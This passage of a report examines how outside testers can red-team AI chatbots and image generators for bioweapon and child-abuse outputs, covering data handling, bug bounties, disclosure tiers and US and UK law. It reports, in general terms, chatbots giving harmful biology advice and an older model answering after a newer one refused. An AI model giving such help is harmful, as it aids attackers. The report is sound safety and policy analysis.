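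The New York Times used this method in 2019 to test search engines. Its reporters wrote a program that entered search terms related to child abuse into Bing and other search engines and checked the resulting images with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool. The program found dozens of known abuse images, including some returned by Bing, which Microsoft also runs. The reporters did not view the images, but reported them to child-protection organisations.

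In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory applied hash matching to LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images that developers used to train image generators. LAION-5B's makers had already tried to remove abuse images with hashes and keyword searches, according to Creţu and colleagues. The Stanford study still found more than 3,200 suspected abuse images, about 1,000 of which outside organisations confirmed. It used other software as well as hashes, because many abuse images are not on any hash list. The total was a minimum because many links no longer worked.

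Both studies looked for images that already existed. An image generator usually makes a new picture, whose hash will not resemble any on the list. If a tester collected 1,000 generated images and found no matches, all of them could still be illegal. A match would show only that the generator had closely reproduced a known image.

Classifiers can look for new abuse images, but their counts are less reliable. Suppose ten of the 1,000 images are illegal, and a classifier catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag about 59 images, nearly six times the true number. To correct the count, someone would have to look at the flagged images, which the tester wanted to avoid.

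### Copies the tester cannot delete

A chatbot's answer is usually stored in at least three places: the tester's computer, the account's chat history and the provider's logs. The tester can encrypt the local copy and move it to an offline machine. The tester should turn off automatic cloud backups before the test begins, or they will create a fourth copy. If the provider closes the account, the tester may be unable to delete the chat history.

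Testers don't control the provider's logs. OpenAI keeps developers' requests for 30 days by default, but logs may last far longer. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), people who join the company's biology testing programme agree that it may store, share and publish the data they submit indefinitely. Testers therefore can't guarantee to an ethics committee that they will destroy every copy.

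The provider's logs can make it easier for the tester to delete their own copy of a hazardous answer. Before deleting it, the tester can record its hash, the account and the time. If the provider later disputes the result, it can retrieve the text from its logs, and anyone can check that the hash matches. This works only if the provider agrees to preserve the record, so the tester should ask for that before the normal retention period ends. If the provider refuses, the tester may have to keep one sealed copy.

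The approved plan should set a deletion date, because a researcher can always find a reason to keep data longer. Creţu and colleagues committed to deleting the generators that imitated real children once their study was published. If an image is illegal, the tester should instead isolate it, report it and let the authorities decide what happens to the file, since deleting it might destroy evidence and keeping it might be an offence.

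The requests also need protection. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful biology questions and forbids them to share it. Ackerman and colleagues' questions name real biological warfare agents, but the researchers reduced the danger by not supplying model answers.

### Telling the provider

A tester who obtains a dangerous answer must decide when to tell the provider. If the tester reports it immediately, the provider will learn about the test and may treat the remaining accounts differently. If the tester waits a month to see which accounts get banned, other users may obtain the same answer. The tester should report at once if the answer could really help an attacker, even though this may ruin the test. The report only needs to identify the account and the time, because the provider can find the text in its own logs.

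Anthropic and OpenAI run bug bounties for biology, which pay outsiders to find ways past their safeguards. The companies mainly want "universal jailbreaks", techniques that work across many questions. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for one. OpenAI doubled its top reward to $50,000 in July 2026, when it turned its bounty into a permanent private programme, according to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). To take part in either programme, applicants must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

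Those agreements would prevent a tester from publishing much. Anthropic's participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose anything else, including weaknesses that Anthropic has already fixed. The agreement for OpenAI's previous round covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

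A bounty is therefore a good way to get a weakness fixed but a poor way to inform the public about enforcement. Anthropic says one aim of its programme is to test how well its monitoring detects vulnerabilities, but it doesn't promise to publish the results. It also gives participants separate access to the model for authorised testing, so how it treats them may reveal little about how it treats ordinary accounts.

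### The transcripts of April 2026

Testers may go to the press instead. For an April 2026 investigation, scientists shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations with The New York Times, which passed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity.

The paper described what the conversations were about and quoted a few phrases. ChatGPT explained how to use a weather balloon to spread biological material over a US city, Google's Gemini ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to the cattle or pork industry, and Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin to sterilise rodents. Esvelt, who obtained these answers, told the paper that a biologist could adapt the toxin to people fairly easily.

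Much of the evidence stayed private. Relman asked the paper not to name the pathogen he had discussed with the chatbot, and his agreement with the chatbot's maker prevented him from naming the product. Esvelt withheld some of his chats. The scientist who received the 8,000-word protocol remained anonymous because he feared for his career.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all said the chats lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said plausible-sounding text is very different from what a person would need to act. OpenAI said the balloon example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Google's biologists concluded that Gemini's answers were public information and not harmful, and the company said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions.

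Sanderford has a point. Even the scientist who received the virus protocol said it was partly wrong, and virologist Gustavo Palacios doubted that an amateur could build a virus. But Palacios did worry about experienced people using AI. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, said that such people often struggle less with making a virus than with turning it into a weapon, so the logistical advice could help them even if it would be useless to a beginner.

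Readers can't settle the argument because the paper rightly left out the details it depends on. The seven experts could read the transcripts, but the scientists had chosen which conversations to share. It would be fairer for the testers and the company to agree on a panel, show it all the relevant answers and publish only its scores. The panel could rate accuracy, completeness and novelty separately, as Ackerman and colleagues asked their specialists to do. The accuracy and completeness scores would address Anthropic's objection that an answer may sound plausible without being usable, and the novelty score would address Google's claim that the information was already public.

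The investigation also shows that a fix to one model may not cover older ones. Esvelt said that Anthropic had changed Claude to refuse questions about a particular microbe that threatens agriculture. When the reporters asked about it, Claude refused but suggested switching to an older model, which described the best conditions for the microbe to destroy crops. Anthropic said it offers the older models deliberately because they are less likely to give harmful information. Before publishing, a tester should still check whether the provider has fixed every version that the public can use.

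### What to publish

Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* offers the most detailed rules for publication. The forum, an association of leading AI developers, divides information into what anyone may see, what only trusted experts may see and what should stay with those responsible for fixing the problem. It wrote the rules for tests of what models can do in biology, but they can be adapted to the 40 accounts:

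| Who may see it | What the tester would share | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general method, number of accounts, overall ban rate and limits of the study | Readers can judge the result without learning how to repeat the misuse |
| Trusted researchers, government agencies and other AI developers | Full descriptions of the imagined attackers, detailed methods and analysis | Experts can check the work, but the details might help an attacker |
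| The provider and, if necessary, national security agencies | The exact requests that got past the safeguards, and where to find the answers in the provider's logs | They can fix the problem |

A very low ban rate is hard to place in this table, because misusers can use it to choose a provider. The forum advises against publishing findings that reveal an exploitable weakness until the developer has fixed it. Details of specific weaknesses can be shared more widely after a fix or after a set period, such as 12 months. A time limit, which Anthropic's bounty terms lack, stops a provider from keeping a result secret by never fixing the problem. But enforcement changes quickly, so a ban rate published after 12 months may describe a system that no longer exists.

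Researchers also disagree about whether to name the model they tested. The forum is wary of drawing attention to especially vulnerable models but would generally name one that is already public, so that outside security experts can help. Ackerman and colleagues tested an openly available model and withheld its name, because it refused so few questions that naming it might have led attackers to use it. Their caution makes sense for a model that anyone can download, since its developer can't recall the copies. When one company controls the service, naming that company puts pressure on it to improve, and the tester can warn it first.

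Some experts consulted by the forum want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the details should reveal little that is dangerous. By the same reasoning, a tester who reports that a provider banned 38 of 40 accounts should publish more of the method than one who reports that it banned none. The public would then see the least detail about the worst results, which is another reason to let trusted outsiders check them.

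The Tech Coalition worries more about readers misunderstanding the numbers. It gives the example of 500 harmful outputs, which would be a failure rate of 50% in 1,000 attempts but 0.005% in 10 million. A company may also report more failures only because it has started testing more thoroughly. The group therefore wants companies to explain what they tested, how they tested it and what they changed as a result.

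Even a harmless dataset may be better kept private. Creţu and colleagues published their code but withheld a set of ordinary pictures they had labelled by hand as showing children or not. Offenders could have used the labels to check their own tools for collecting pictures of children.

### Harm to the people who do the testing

Hazardous outputs can distress even experienced testers. Relman, who has advised the US government on biological threats, was so shaken by the plan the chatbot gave him that he went for a walk to clear his head. His confidentiality agreement also limited what he could say about it afterwards. Testers under such agreements should have a counsellor or colleague they are allowed to speak to freely.

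Abuse images can do more serious harm. Kale and colleagues warn that exposure can cause trauma, including post-traumatic stress disorder. Researchers have documented such harm among content moderators, police and people who label data, but it is still unclear how AI-generated abuse images affect testers.

Some review tools blur images until the viewer chooses to see them clearly. Employers can also limit the hours staff spend on such work, rotate them to other tasks and let them withdraw without giving a reason. Kale and colleagues say that finding out how well protective features work for testers will require studies with their employers. Automated testing reduces exposure further, but Kale and colleagues think image generators still need human testers because offenders quickly find new ways around the safeguards.

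Before they agree to take part, testers also need to know what they may see. Creţu and colleagues told their online raters that they were joining a general image study, and only afterwards that some pictures might have come from AI. Delaying that disclosure was reasonable for pictures of children in glasses, but would be indefensible for anything that might shock the viewer.

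## Which material cannot lawfully be tested, and what do testers do instead?

A tester who receives instructions for a weapon can encrypt them, limit who reads them and delete them later. These precautions don't work for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because making or holding an illegal image is a crime, however carefully the tester stores it.

### Why a good purpose is not enough

Weapon instructions do most of their harm when someone acts on them, whereas a photograph of child abuse records a crime that has already happened, and its circulation harms the child further. The US Supreme Court relied on this difference in New York v. Ferber (1982), when it held that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect such images. According to the judgment in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the Court let states punish people for keeping such images at home in Osborne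 v. Ohio (1990), in order to shrink the market.

The law makes no exception for research or journalism. In United States v. Matthews (2000), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a radio journalist who said he had exchanged child sexual abuse images online while researching a story. The court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave him no defence.

AI companies have no federal protection either, even when they test their own models. Mithani (2025) writes in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that NCMEC, which runs the CyberTipline, is the only group the federal government authorises to handle CSAM. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, has to rely on partners who are allowed to store and review the material. If one of its models performs badly, Thorn's engineers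 must wait for those partners to tell them what went wrong.

### What US federal law forbids

The main offences are in the U.S. Code chapter *Sexual Exploitation and Other Abuse of Children* (2022). Section 2252A makes it a crime to knowingly distribute, receive or possess "child pornography", the term federal statutes still use for CSAM. Receiving an image carries five to 20 years in prison, and possessing one carries up to ten years, or up to 20 if the child is under 12.

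Under 18 U.S.C. § 2256(8), child pornography includes images made with a real child, computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real child, and images altered so that an identifiable child appears to be engaged in sexual conduct. The definition covers only visual material, so it excludes a chatbot's written description of abuse.

A defendant has a defence under section 2252A if nobody used a real child to produce the image, unless the image shows an identifiable child. A tester might struggle to prove that nobody used a real child to produce an AI-generated image. Providers rarely disclose all their training data, and no court appears to have settled whether a generator trained on photographs of real abuse "uses" those children each time it makes an image.

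Prosecutors can also treat an image as obscenity under Section 1466A, which covers visual depictions of any kind, including drawings and cartoons, if they are obscene and show a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The minor does not have to exist. To decide whether a work is obscene, courts ask whether, by community standards, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, whether it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and whether it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

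Scientific value depends on the work itself. An image doesn't obviously gain that value by being made for research, though a tester might claim that it does.

Both statutes contain a narrow defence for people who possess fewer than three images. Under PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2252A*, the person must have quickly and in good faith destroyed the images or reported them to law enforcement and handed them over. That section and the obscenity statute, in the U.S. Code (2010), also require that the person did not keep the images or let anyone outside law enforcement see them. A tester who showed a picture to a colleague to check whether it was illegal would therefore lose the defence.

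The defence also applies only to possession. It would not help a tester whom prosecutors charged with producing or receiving the same image.

An unsuccessful request can also be a crime, because both statutes punish attempts. For example, trying to make and share an altered image of an identifiable child carries a maximum of 15 years in prison, the same as succeeding, according to LegalFix's *Certain activities relating to material constituting or containing child pornography*.

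### Children who do not exist

The law is least settled for realistic images of children who don't exist. In 1996 Congress banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaged in sexual conduct, even if no child was involved. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002). It reasoned that earlier cases had allowed bans to protect the children in the pictures, and these pictures had no such victims.

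The government argued that offenders could use artificial images to groom children, and that such images would make it harder to prove that other images were real. The Court replied that the government could not ban lawful speech just because someone might misuse it or because it resembled unlawful speech. The Court did not rule on altered images of real children, and its decision did not protect obscenity. Congress passed the obscenity provision, section 1466A, the following year.

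Image generators have since made the question much more pressing. In October 2023 Meta reported an Instagram user to the CyberTipline for sending a minor what looked like AI-generated abuse images. Police traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and searched his home and devices. Prosecutors allege that he made hundreds of images with Stable Diffusion, which people can run on their own computers. According to the appeals court's judgment, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), they charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a minor.

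On 25 August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit agreed with the trial judge that prosecutors could not pursue the possession charge against Anderegg. The Supreme Court had protected people who keep obscene material at home in Stanley v. Georgia (1969). It made an exception in Osborne for images of real children, but the government conceded that Anderegg's images showed no real children. The appeals court expressed "misgivings" about the result and said that only the Supreme Court could change it.

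This decision gives testers little protection. The charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images remain, and a tester who makes a generator create an image may have produced it. Anderegg ran the software on his own laptop, whereas an online provider sends the image to the user over the internet. The government could therefore charge the tester with receiving it, because the right to keep obscene material at home includes no right to receive it. A judge also might not treat a university laboratory as a home. The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

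The protection is narrow. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction over anime images of fictional children because the images were obscene. Seaton was charged under the part of section 1466A that covers production, distribution and receipt, so the two rulings don't directly conflict. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) asked the Supreme Court in March to hear Seaton's case.

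Two of the three judges in Anderegg's case also asked for the Supreme Court's guidance. They raised a point the government had not argued, that developers have trained image generators on data containing hundreds of real abuse images. Demand for artificial images might then increase demand for real ones as training material. If prosecutors could prove this, the reasoning in Osborne might apply after all. The judges did not have enough evidence to decide. In November, Calvert's *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) still called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

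### The Arkansas exemption

Arkansas has tried to protect testers. In April 2025 the state made it a crime to possess computer-generated images that an ordinary person would take for real child abuse. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences* (2025) notes that the law exempts material viewed during good-faith AI safety evaluations. The Arkansas Legislature's *HB1877* (2025) defines "adversarial testing" to include red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

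Arkansas can exempt testers only from its own laws, so federal prosecutors could still charge a tester for conduct that the state permits. They would have to show a connection with interstate or foreign commerce, but this is easy when the tester uses an online service. In Anderegg's case, the government planned to rely on the facts that his computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet.

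A tester in Arkansas would also probably use a provider whose staff and servers are in other states, where the exemption doesn't apply. The provider would have a duty to report the tester, just as it would for any other user.

### The law in England and Wales

In England and Wales, for example, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" (an image that appears to be a photograph) of a child. The maximum sentence is ten years. English courts have treated downloading an image, or deliberately opening it on a screen, as making it. A tester who asked a chatbot for such an image and then viewed it could therefore be guilty of making it, not just possessing it.

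| Type of image | US federal law | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real child being abused | A crime to receive, share or possess, even at home | A crime to make, share or possess |
| Realistic image altered to show an identifiable child | Within the main offence, but the Supreme Court left its constitutionality open in 2002 | Treated like a photograph |
| Realistic image of a child who does not exist | If obscene, a crime to make, share or receive, but the Seventh Circuit protects possession at home; if not obscene, probably protected | Treated like a photograph |
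| Drawing or cartoon | The same obscenity rules | A crime to possess if it is pornographic and meets the other tests in a 2009 Act |

A person charged with possessing indecent photographs of children can argue that they had a legitimate reason. In Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions (2000), a university lecturer said he had collected such photographs for academic research. The court accepted that research could be a legitimate reason but said that judges should be sceptical and ask whether the defendant was a genuine researcher who had no alternative to possessing the material.

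The 1978 Act has no equivalent defence for making an image. It does allow making an image when necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but the defendant must prove that it was necessary. A tester could argue that exposing a weak safeguard prevents crime. A prosecutor could reply that the tester should have used an indirect method or gone to a body that already works with the police. Parliament has let ministers create a defence for some testers, but it would not protect anyone who doesn't meet its terms.

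Text can also be illegal. Under the Serious Crime Act 2015, possessing an item that contains advice or guidance about sexually abusing children carries up to three years in prison. A chatbot's reply could be such an item if the tester saved it. The Act protects people who receive the material unsolicited and do not keep it for an unreasonable time, but a tester would have asked for it, and so would have to rely on having a legitimate reason.

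US law on text is narrower, but testers still face some legal risk. In United States v. Whorley (2008), a federal appeals court upheld a man's convictions for obscene emails that described the abuse of children only in words.

Some other material is also a crime to hold in the UK. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess a document likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to view one online, without a reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Weapon instructions from one of the tester's 40 accounts might count as such a document. Unlike the law on making CSAM, the Act has expressly recognised academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses since 2019. A tester who works for a charity or a security company would need to show that the work counts as academic research or that they had another reasonable excuse. Passing a terrorist publication to others can be a separate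 offence.

The UK also bans possession of some extreme pornography involving adults. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent. Testers can still test this kind of misuse if a colleague agrees to be the target, because the offence depends on the lack of consent. Separate laws restrict nuclear secrets.

### Forty illegal requests

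If the tester used the 40 accounts to ask an image generator for CSAM, each request might already be a crime. US federal courts generally convict someone of an attempt only if they intended to commit the offence and took a substantial step towards it. Sending the request could well be a substantial step, so the case might depend on what the tester intended.

The tester could say they hoped for a refusal and never wanted an image. A prosecutor could answer that the tester deliberately asked for one, knowing that the generator might provide it, and that a good motive is not a defence. The tester's research plan might support the prosecutor if its stated aim was to find out whether the generator would produce CSAM. Even a large provider, OpenAI, asks US states in its *Child Protection Blueprint* to clarify when an attempt is a crime.

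If the generator complied, it would create the image on the provider's machines before the tester received anything. Withholding the output, which works well for weapon instructions, would not prevent the offence. A prosecutor could argue that the tester produced the image with someone else's computer. If the provider had agreed to the test, its staff might have helped produce it. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that developers, researchers and company representatives can face legal risk merely for providing a model that people use to make such images.

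The defence for a few images would not reliably protect a tester. If each account had a one in 20 chance of receiving one image, the tester would have about a one in three chance of getting three or more. Many generators return several pictures at once, so one successful request could exceed the limit.

If the safeguards worked, the provider might report the tester. Section 2258A requires US providers to report to the CyberTipline when they learn of an apparent offence involving CSAM. They must then preserve the reported material for a year, which gives investigators more time. The reporting duty doesn't cover obscenity offences under section 1466A, so the law may not require a report about a wholly artificial image. Pfefferkorn, in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, expects platforms to report artificial and real images alike and leave the authorities to determine which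 are which.

The provider would have no reason to mark its reports as resulting from a test. The Tech Coalition's reporting template is for companies that find illegal images during their own testing, not for users who later claim to have been testers. The authorities could receive 40 reports about 40 apparent suspects.

If no police came, the tester would still not know whether the provider had broken the law. Section 2258A requires providers to report the apparent offences they know about, but doesn't require them to search for offences. A provider that never noticed the 40 requests might have no duty to report them. Alternatively, the provider might have noticed them and filed reports that the police chose not to pursue.

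A direct test by an unauthorised outsider is indefensible because the tester risks prosecution whether or not the safeguards work, and may not learn whether the provider sent a report.

### Testing refusals with text

Testers have to use methods that involve no illegal images. The Tech Coalition advises companies to involve lawyers and child-safety specialists in deciding which risks they can test directly and which need a lawful substitute.

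A provider can test whether its systems refuse written requests by running the requests through a private copy of the classifier that screens users' messages and recording only whether the classifier blocks each one. The test uses no image generator and the classifier writes no reply, so the test creates neither an image nor an illegal manual. Staff still need legal advice about the requests themselves, particularly if they want to reuse messages from real offenders.

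The provider can also check whether a text model refuses to help someone groom a child or find abuse material. This is riskier because the model may answer, and in England the answer could be illegal to possess. The software should therefore stop at the first sign that the model is complying.

A private test like this doesn't cover bans or reports because no customer's account is involved. It might show that the classifier blocks 99 requests in 100, but not whether anyone would review an account that sent them. An outsider who sent the same requests from an ordinary account might receive a warning or a ban, but would be attempting, or appearing to attempt, a serious crime, and might cause a false report to NCMEC.

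### Testing children and sexual content separately

A tester can check separately whether an image generator draws clothed children in ordinary settings and whether it draws nude adults. According to Mithani, Thorn suggests that a model that can do both can also combine them. A developer can use this method before release to decide whether to remove one of the abilities.

The test cannot prove that the model will produce CSAM, since other safeguards may block the combination. A model that fails to draw one of the two isn't necessarily safe either. The study of children wearing glasses found that filtering children out of the training data may not remove a model's ability to draw them.

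Even in this test, a generator asked for a nude adult may produce someone who looks under 18, and the tester would then need to treat the picture as potentially illegal. Classifiers that block any picture in which the person looks young make it safer to test the sexual half, although they will sometimes make mistakes.

Neither request should lead to a ban for child exploitation, because neither asks for such material. If the provider bans the account anyway, it may be enforcing a rule against adult nudity. The tester therefore doesn't learn how the provider treats someone who asks for the combination, or whether it would report them.

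### Hiring Thorn

AI companies can hire Thorn to red-team their models for risks to children. Thorn employs specialists who track offenders' tactics, so its tests can be more realistic than those of a general safety team. It can look for weaknesses in how a model handles lawful requests and advise the company on fixing them.

Thorn faces the same criminal law as other testers. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that the organisation would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, describes red teamers in this field as working "with one hand tied behind their backs". A good result in Thorn's tests therefore cannot show that a model would refuse every request an offender might make.

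Thorn's client knows about the test and will probably arrange for Thorn to keep its access. The results therefore won't show whether reviewers would ban or report an ordinary user who behaved the same way. A company could also ask Thorn to assess its review procedures, but that would show what staff are supposed to do rather than what they do with a real account.

The public may learn little from this work. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation, but did not explain how. Mithani suggests that companies may avoid discussing such tests because they fear the legal consequences.

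### Inspecting the training data

Investigators can use hash matching to search a model's training data for known CSAM without anyone having to view the images. If they find any, the developer can remove it and, if necessary, train a new model. The search requires no harmful prompts and produces no new images.

If investigators download a public collection of pictures to search it, they may download illegal images as well. It is safer to check the hashes or links that come with the collection and let an authorised organisation retrieve and confirm any suspected files. To check a private collection, investigators need the developer's help.

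Finding no CSAM in a model's training data is weak evidence that the model can't produce it, because the model might combine lawful pictures of children with lawful pornography. A search that does find CSAM is also hard to interpret, since later safeguards may prevent the model from producing it. Neither result shows whether the provider bans or reports users, because training data contains no record of what the provider does to them.

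### Checking bans and reports without CSAM

A provider could test the later steps with an agreed marker. It would add the hash of a harmless picture, such as a photograph of a chair, to its list of known abuse images as a test entry. An auditor would upload that picture from an ordinary account. If the system worked, it would flag the upload, close the account and prepare a report. With NCMEC's agreement, the provider could send the report to a test system so that no investigator mistook it for a real one.

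This would show whether a match leads to a ban and a report, and how long each takes. Like any agreed marker, it would not test whether the provider recognises new material or how well its reviewers judge a case.

An auditor could examine that judgement through the provider's records of real cases. If staff had confirmed that 200 accounts were used to try to obtain CSAM, for example, the auditor could count how many the provider closed and how many it reported, without opening any images. If it closed 190 but reported only 80, the auditor could ask why. But the records would not include offenders the provider never noticed.

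## Can the law let some testers go further?

To find out how many offenders a provider misses, a tester would have to send realistic requests for CSAM, which almost nobody can lawfully do. In 2026 the UK Parliament gave ministers the power to exempt some testers from the criminal law. Ministers do not appear to have used the power yet, and its wording fits tests of AI models better than tests of account bans.

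### Who could test, and what they could test

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, create a "technology testing defence" through regulations. The defence would protect people the minister has authorised, and only against the offences listed in section 112.

The Act sets no qualifications for testers, so a minister could authorise a company, a charity, a university or a single researcher, but the government has a narrower group in mind. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* mentions "a small number of organisations", such as AI developers and charities. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to get them removed, as an example. Ministers could also authorise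 their own officials, according to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). None of these examples is an outsider who tests companies without their knowledge.

An authorised tester would need one of two purposes. The first is to investigate whether someone made or adapted technology to create prohibited material, as offenders do when they train an image generator on abuse images. The second is to investigate whether the technology "may be used to create" such material, which would fit tests of an ordinary commercial model. The defence would also cover activities "in connection with" a test, presumably including storing an image and showing it to a colleague who has to judge it.

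Prohibited material means anything that could lead to a charge under one of the listed offences, so it includes some text. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible for the bill in the House of Lords, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) that the government had widened the power, which originally covered only CSAM image generators. The new version also covers extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming children.

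These are the main offences that the defence could cover in England and Wales:

| What a test might produce or involve | What the tester could do without committing the offence |
|---|---|
| Indecent photograph or realistic artificial image of a child | Make, share or possess it |
| Prohibited drawing or cartoon of a child | Possess it |
| Written advice on sexually abusing children | Possess it |
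| AI model made or adapted to create child abuse images | Make, adapt, possess or supply it |
| Fake intimate image of an adult | Request or create it |
| Extreme pornography | Possess it |

Unlike the existing "legitimate reason" defence, the new defence would cover making an image as well as possessing one. It would not protect a tester who receives weapon instructions, because section 112 does not list the terrorism offences.

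The list may also have a gap, because section 112 leaves out the offence in section 107 of the same Act, which covers possessing or publishing certain pornographic images of sexual activity with a child under 16. If a generated image fell under both that offence and the older law on indecent photographs, an authorised tester might have a defence to one charge but not the other. Ministers could fix this by regulations, because section 112 lets them change the list.

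### Conditions, fees and fines

Ministers may attach conditions to an authorisation and may change, suspend or withdraw it. AISI says the safeguards should stop sensitive material from leaking, set clear limits on testing and protect researchers' wellbeing. Ministers may also charge fees, but only to recover the cost of running the scheme. Even those fees could keep out a small charity, though a large AI company could easily pay them.

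The regulations may make it a crime to break a condition, with a fine as the maximum penalty. This is mild compared with the maximum of ten years in prison for making an indecent image of a child. The Act lets ministers decide whether a tester who breaks a condition also loses the defence. Suppose a tester has permission to keep images on one offline computer but copies them to a laptop. The tester could face prosecution for the images themselves if the defence depends on obeying the conditions, but otherwise might only be fined.

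### A power without regulations

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but this only allowed ministers to start writing regulations. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations before any tester can use the defence. After that, ministers can authorise individual testers without a vote. The UK government argued that the list of testers may need to change quickly and that choosing them is an administrative matter.

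Ministers must also consult the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice about rules that fall within their powers, but do not need their consent. According to the Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), this is because the UK government wanted the same criteria and safeguards everywhere and feared that a consent requirement would slow the scheme down. The Scottish government agreed to a single UK-wide system.

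AISI and the Home Office plan to consult companies, child-safety groups, police and academics on the conditions. As of December 2026, there appear to be no regulations, public consultation or authorisations, so a British company that makes its own model produce an illegal image during a test still has to rely on the older law.

The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, may not have to wait, because the Act's new offence on AI models built to create child abuse images has a separate defence for Ofcom's staff, anyone it engages and anyone who assists with its online safety work. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026, but the 1978 law on indecent photographs already has comparable defences for Ofcom and the intelligence agencies, according to the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Ofcom might therefore be able to hire a tester, as long as the test served one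 of its online safety functions.

### Would a test of account bans qualify?

Suppose a minister authorised the tester to use the 40 accounts to ask an image generator for CSAM. The test would clearly qualify if it was meant to find out whether the generator produces the images, but less clearly if it was meant to find out whether the provider bans people who ask.

The government has described the defence in terms of what models can produce. According to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Hanson told the Lords that the defence could help a company understand its models' capabilities and "design out harmful outputs". The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* describes testers assessing models before their release. At that stage there are no ordinary customers to ban. The Act, however, does not limit testing to unreleased models.

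There is a reasonable argument for including bans. Section 111 refers to "technology" rather than models, and a commercial service includes the system that manages its accounts. If a generator produces an illegal image in one of every 20 attempts, a user who makes 100 attempts can expect about five images. A user banned after one attempt has a 5% chance of getting any. Whether someone can use the service to create CSAM therefore depends partly on how quickly the provider bans them.

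This argument is weaker for reports to the police, since a report usually comes after the attempt and does not change what the generator can produce.

A tester may be able to avoid the problem by sending requests to find out whether the service produces illegal images and, in the same test, recording which accounts the provider closes. Only the requests and the images are potentially criminal, so nobody needs a defence to check whether an account is still open.

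However, the tester must really need to know whether the generator can produce the images. If the provider had already admitted that it could, a tester who sent 40 more requests just to count bans would struggle to show that they were testing for that. Ministers couldn't remove this doubt by regulation, because they may change the list of offences but not the Act's definition of testing.

The omission may soon matter more. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that Ofcom's new rules will require platforms that host user-shared content to permanently ban adults who share CSAM or groom children, starting in February 2027 if Parliament approves. The Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* says the rules also cover users who generate CSAM. They may not apply to a chatbot that only answers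 its own user, since they are for user-shared content. Where they do apply, UK law would require bans, but the defence it offers testers was written with image generation in mind.

### When the provider has not agreed

The defence would protect authorised people, and a provider that knows nothing about the test has no authorisation. If a request succeeded, the provider's computers would create an illegal image and probably store a copy.

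The provider would probably not be guilty of making the image, because English courts have required a deliberate act by someone who knew that the image was, or was likely to be, indecent and of a child. That changes once a classifier or reviewer flags the image, because the provider then knowingly holds it. The provider faces the same problem whenever a real offender succeeds, and has to isolate and report the image. But in a test, the state would have authorised someone to cause that problem on purpose.

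A minister could authorise the provider as well. The company would then have to know about the test, though perhaps only a few managers would need to know which accounts were involved. The reviewers could still be unaware of the test, but the authorisation would have to cover them too, because they might open and save the images. The regulations would need to make clear that the authorisation protects staff who don't know they are taking part.

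### When the provider is abroad

American companies run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A UK minister can offer a defence only to offences under UK law, so a tester in London with full UK authorisation could still break US federal law by making an American company's generator produce an illegal image. The authorisation wouldn't protect the company or its staff from US law either.

NCMEC would pass a US provider's reports about the tester to the UK's National Crime Agency. If the Home Office had told the agency which accounts belonged to the tester, officers could set those reports aside. This would prevent a raid on the tester's home but would not stop US prosecutors from bringing a case.

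The provider could instead put a private copy of its generator on computers in the UK for an authorised tester to use. This would test the generator but not the provider's bans. A covert test of an American provider's bans would therefore need permission from both the UK and US governments, and the United States has no procedure for granting it.

### Permission without a duty

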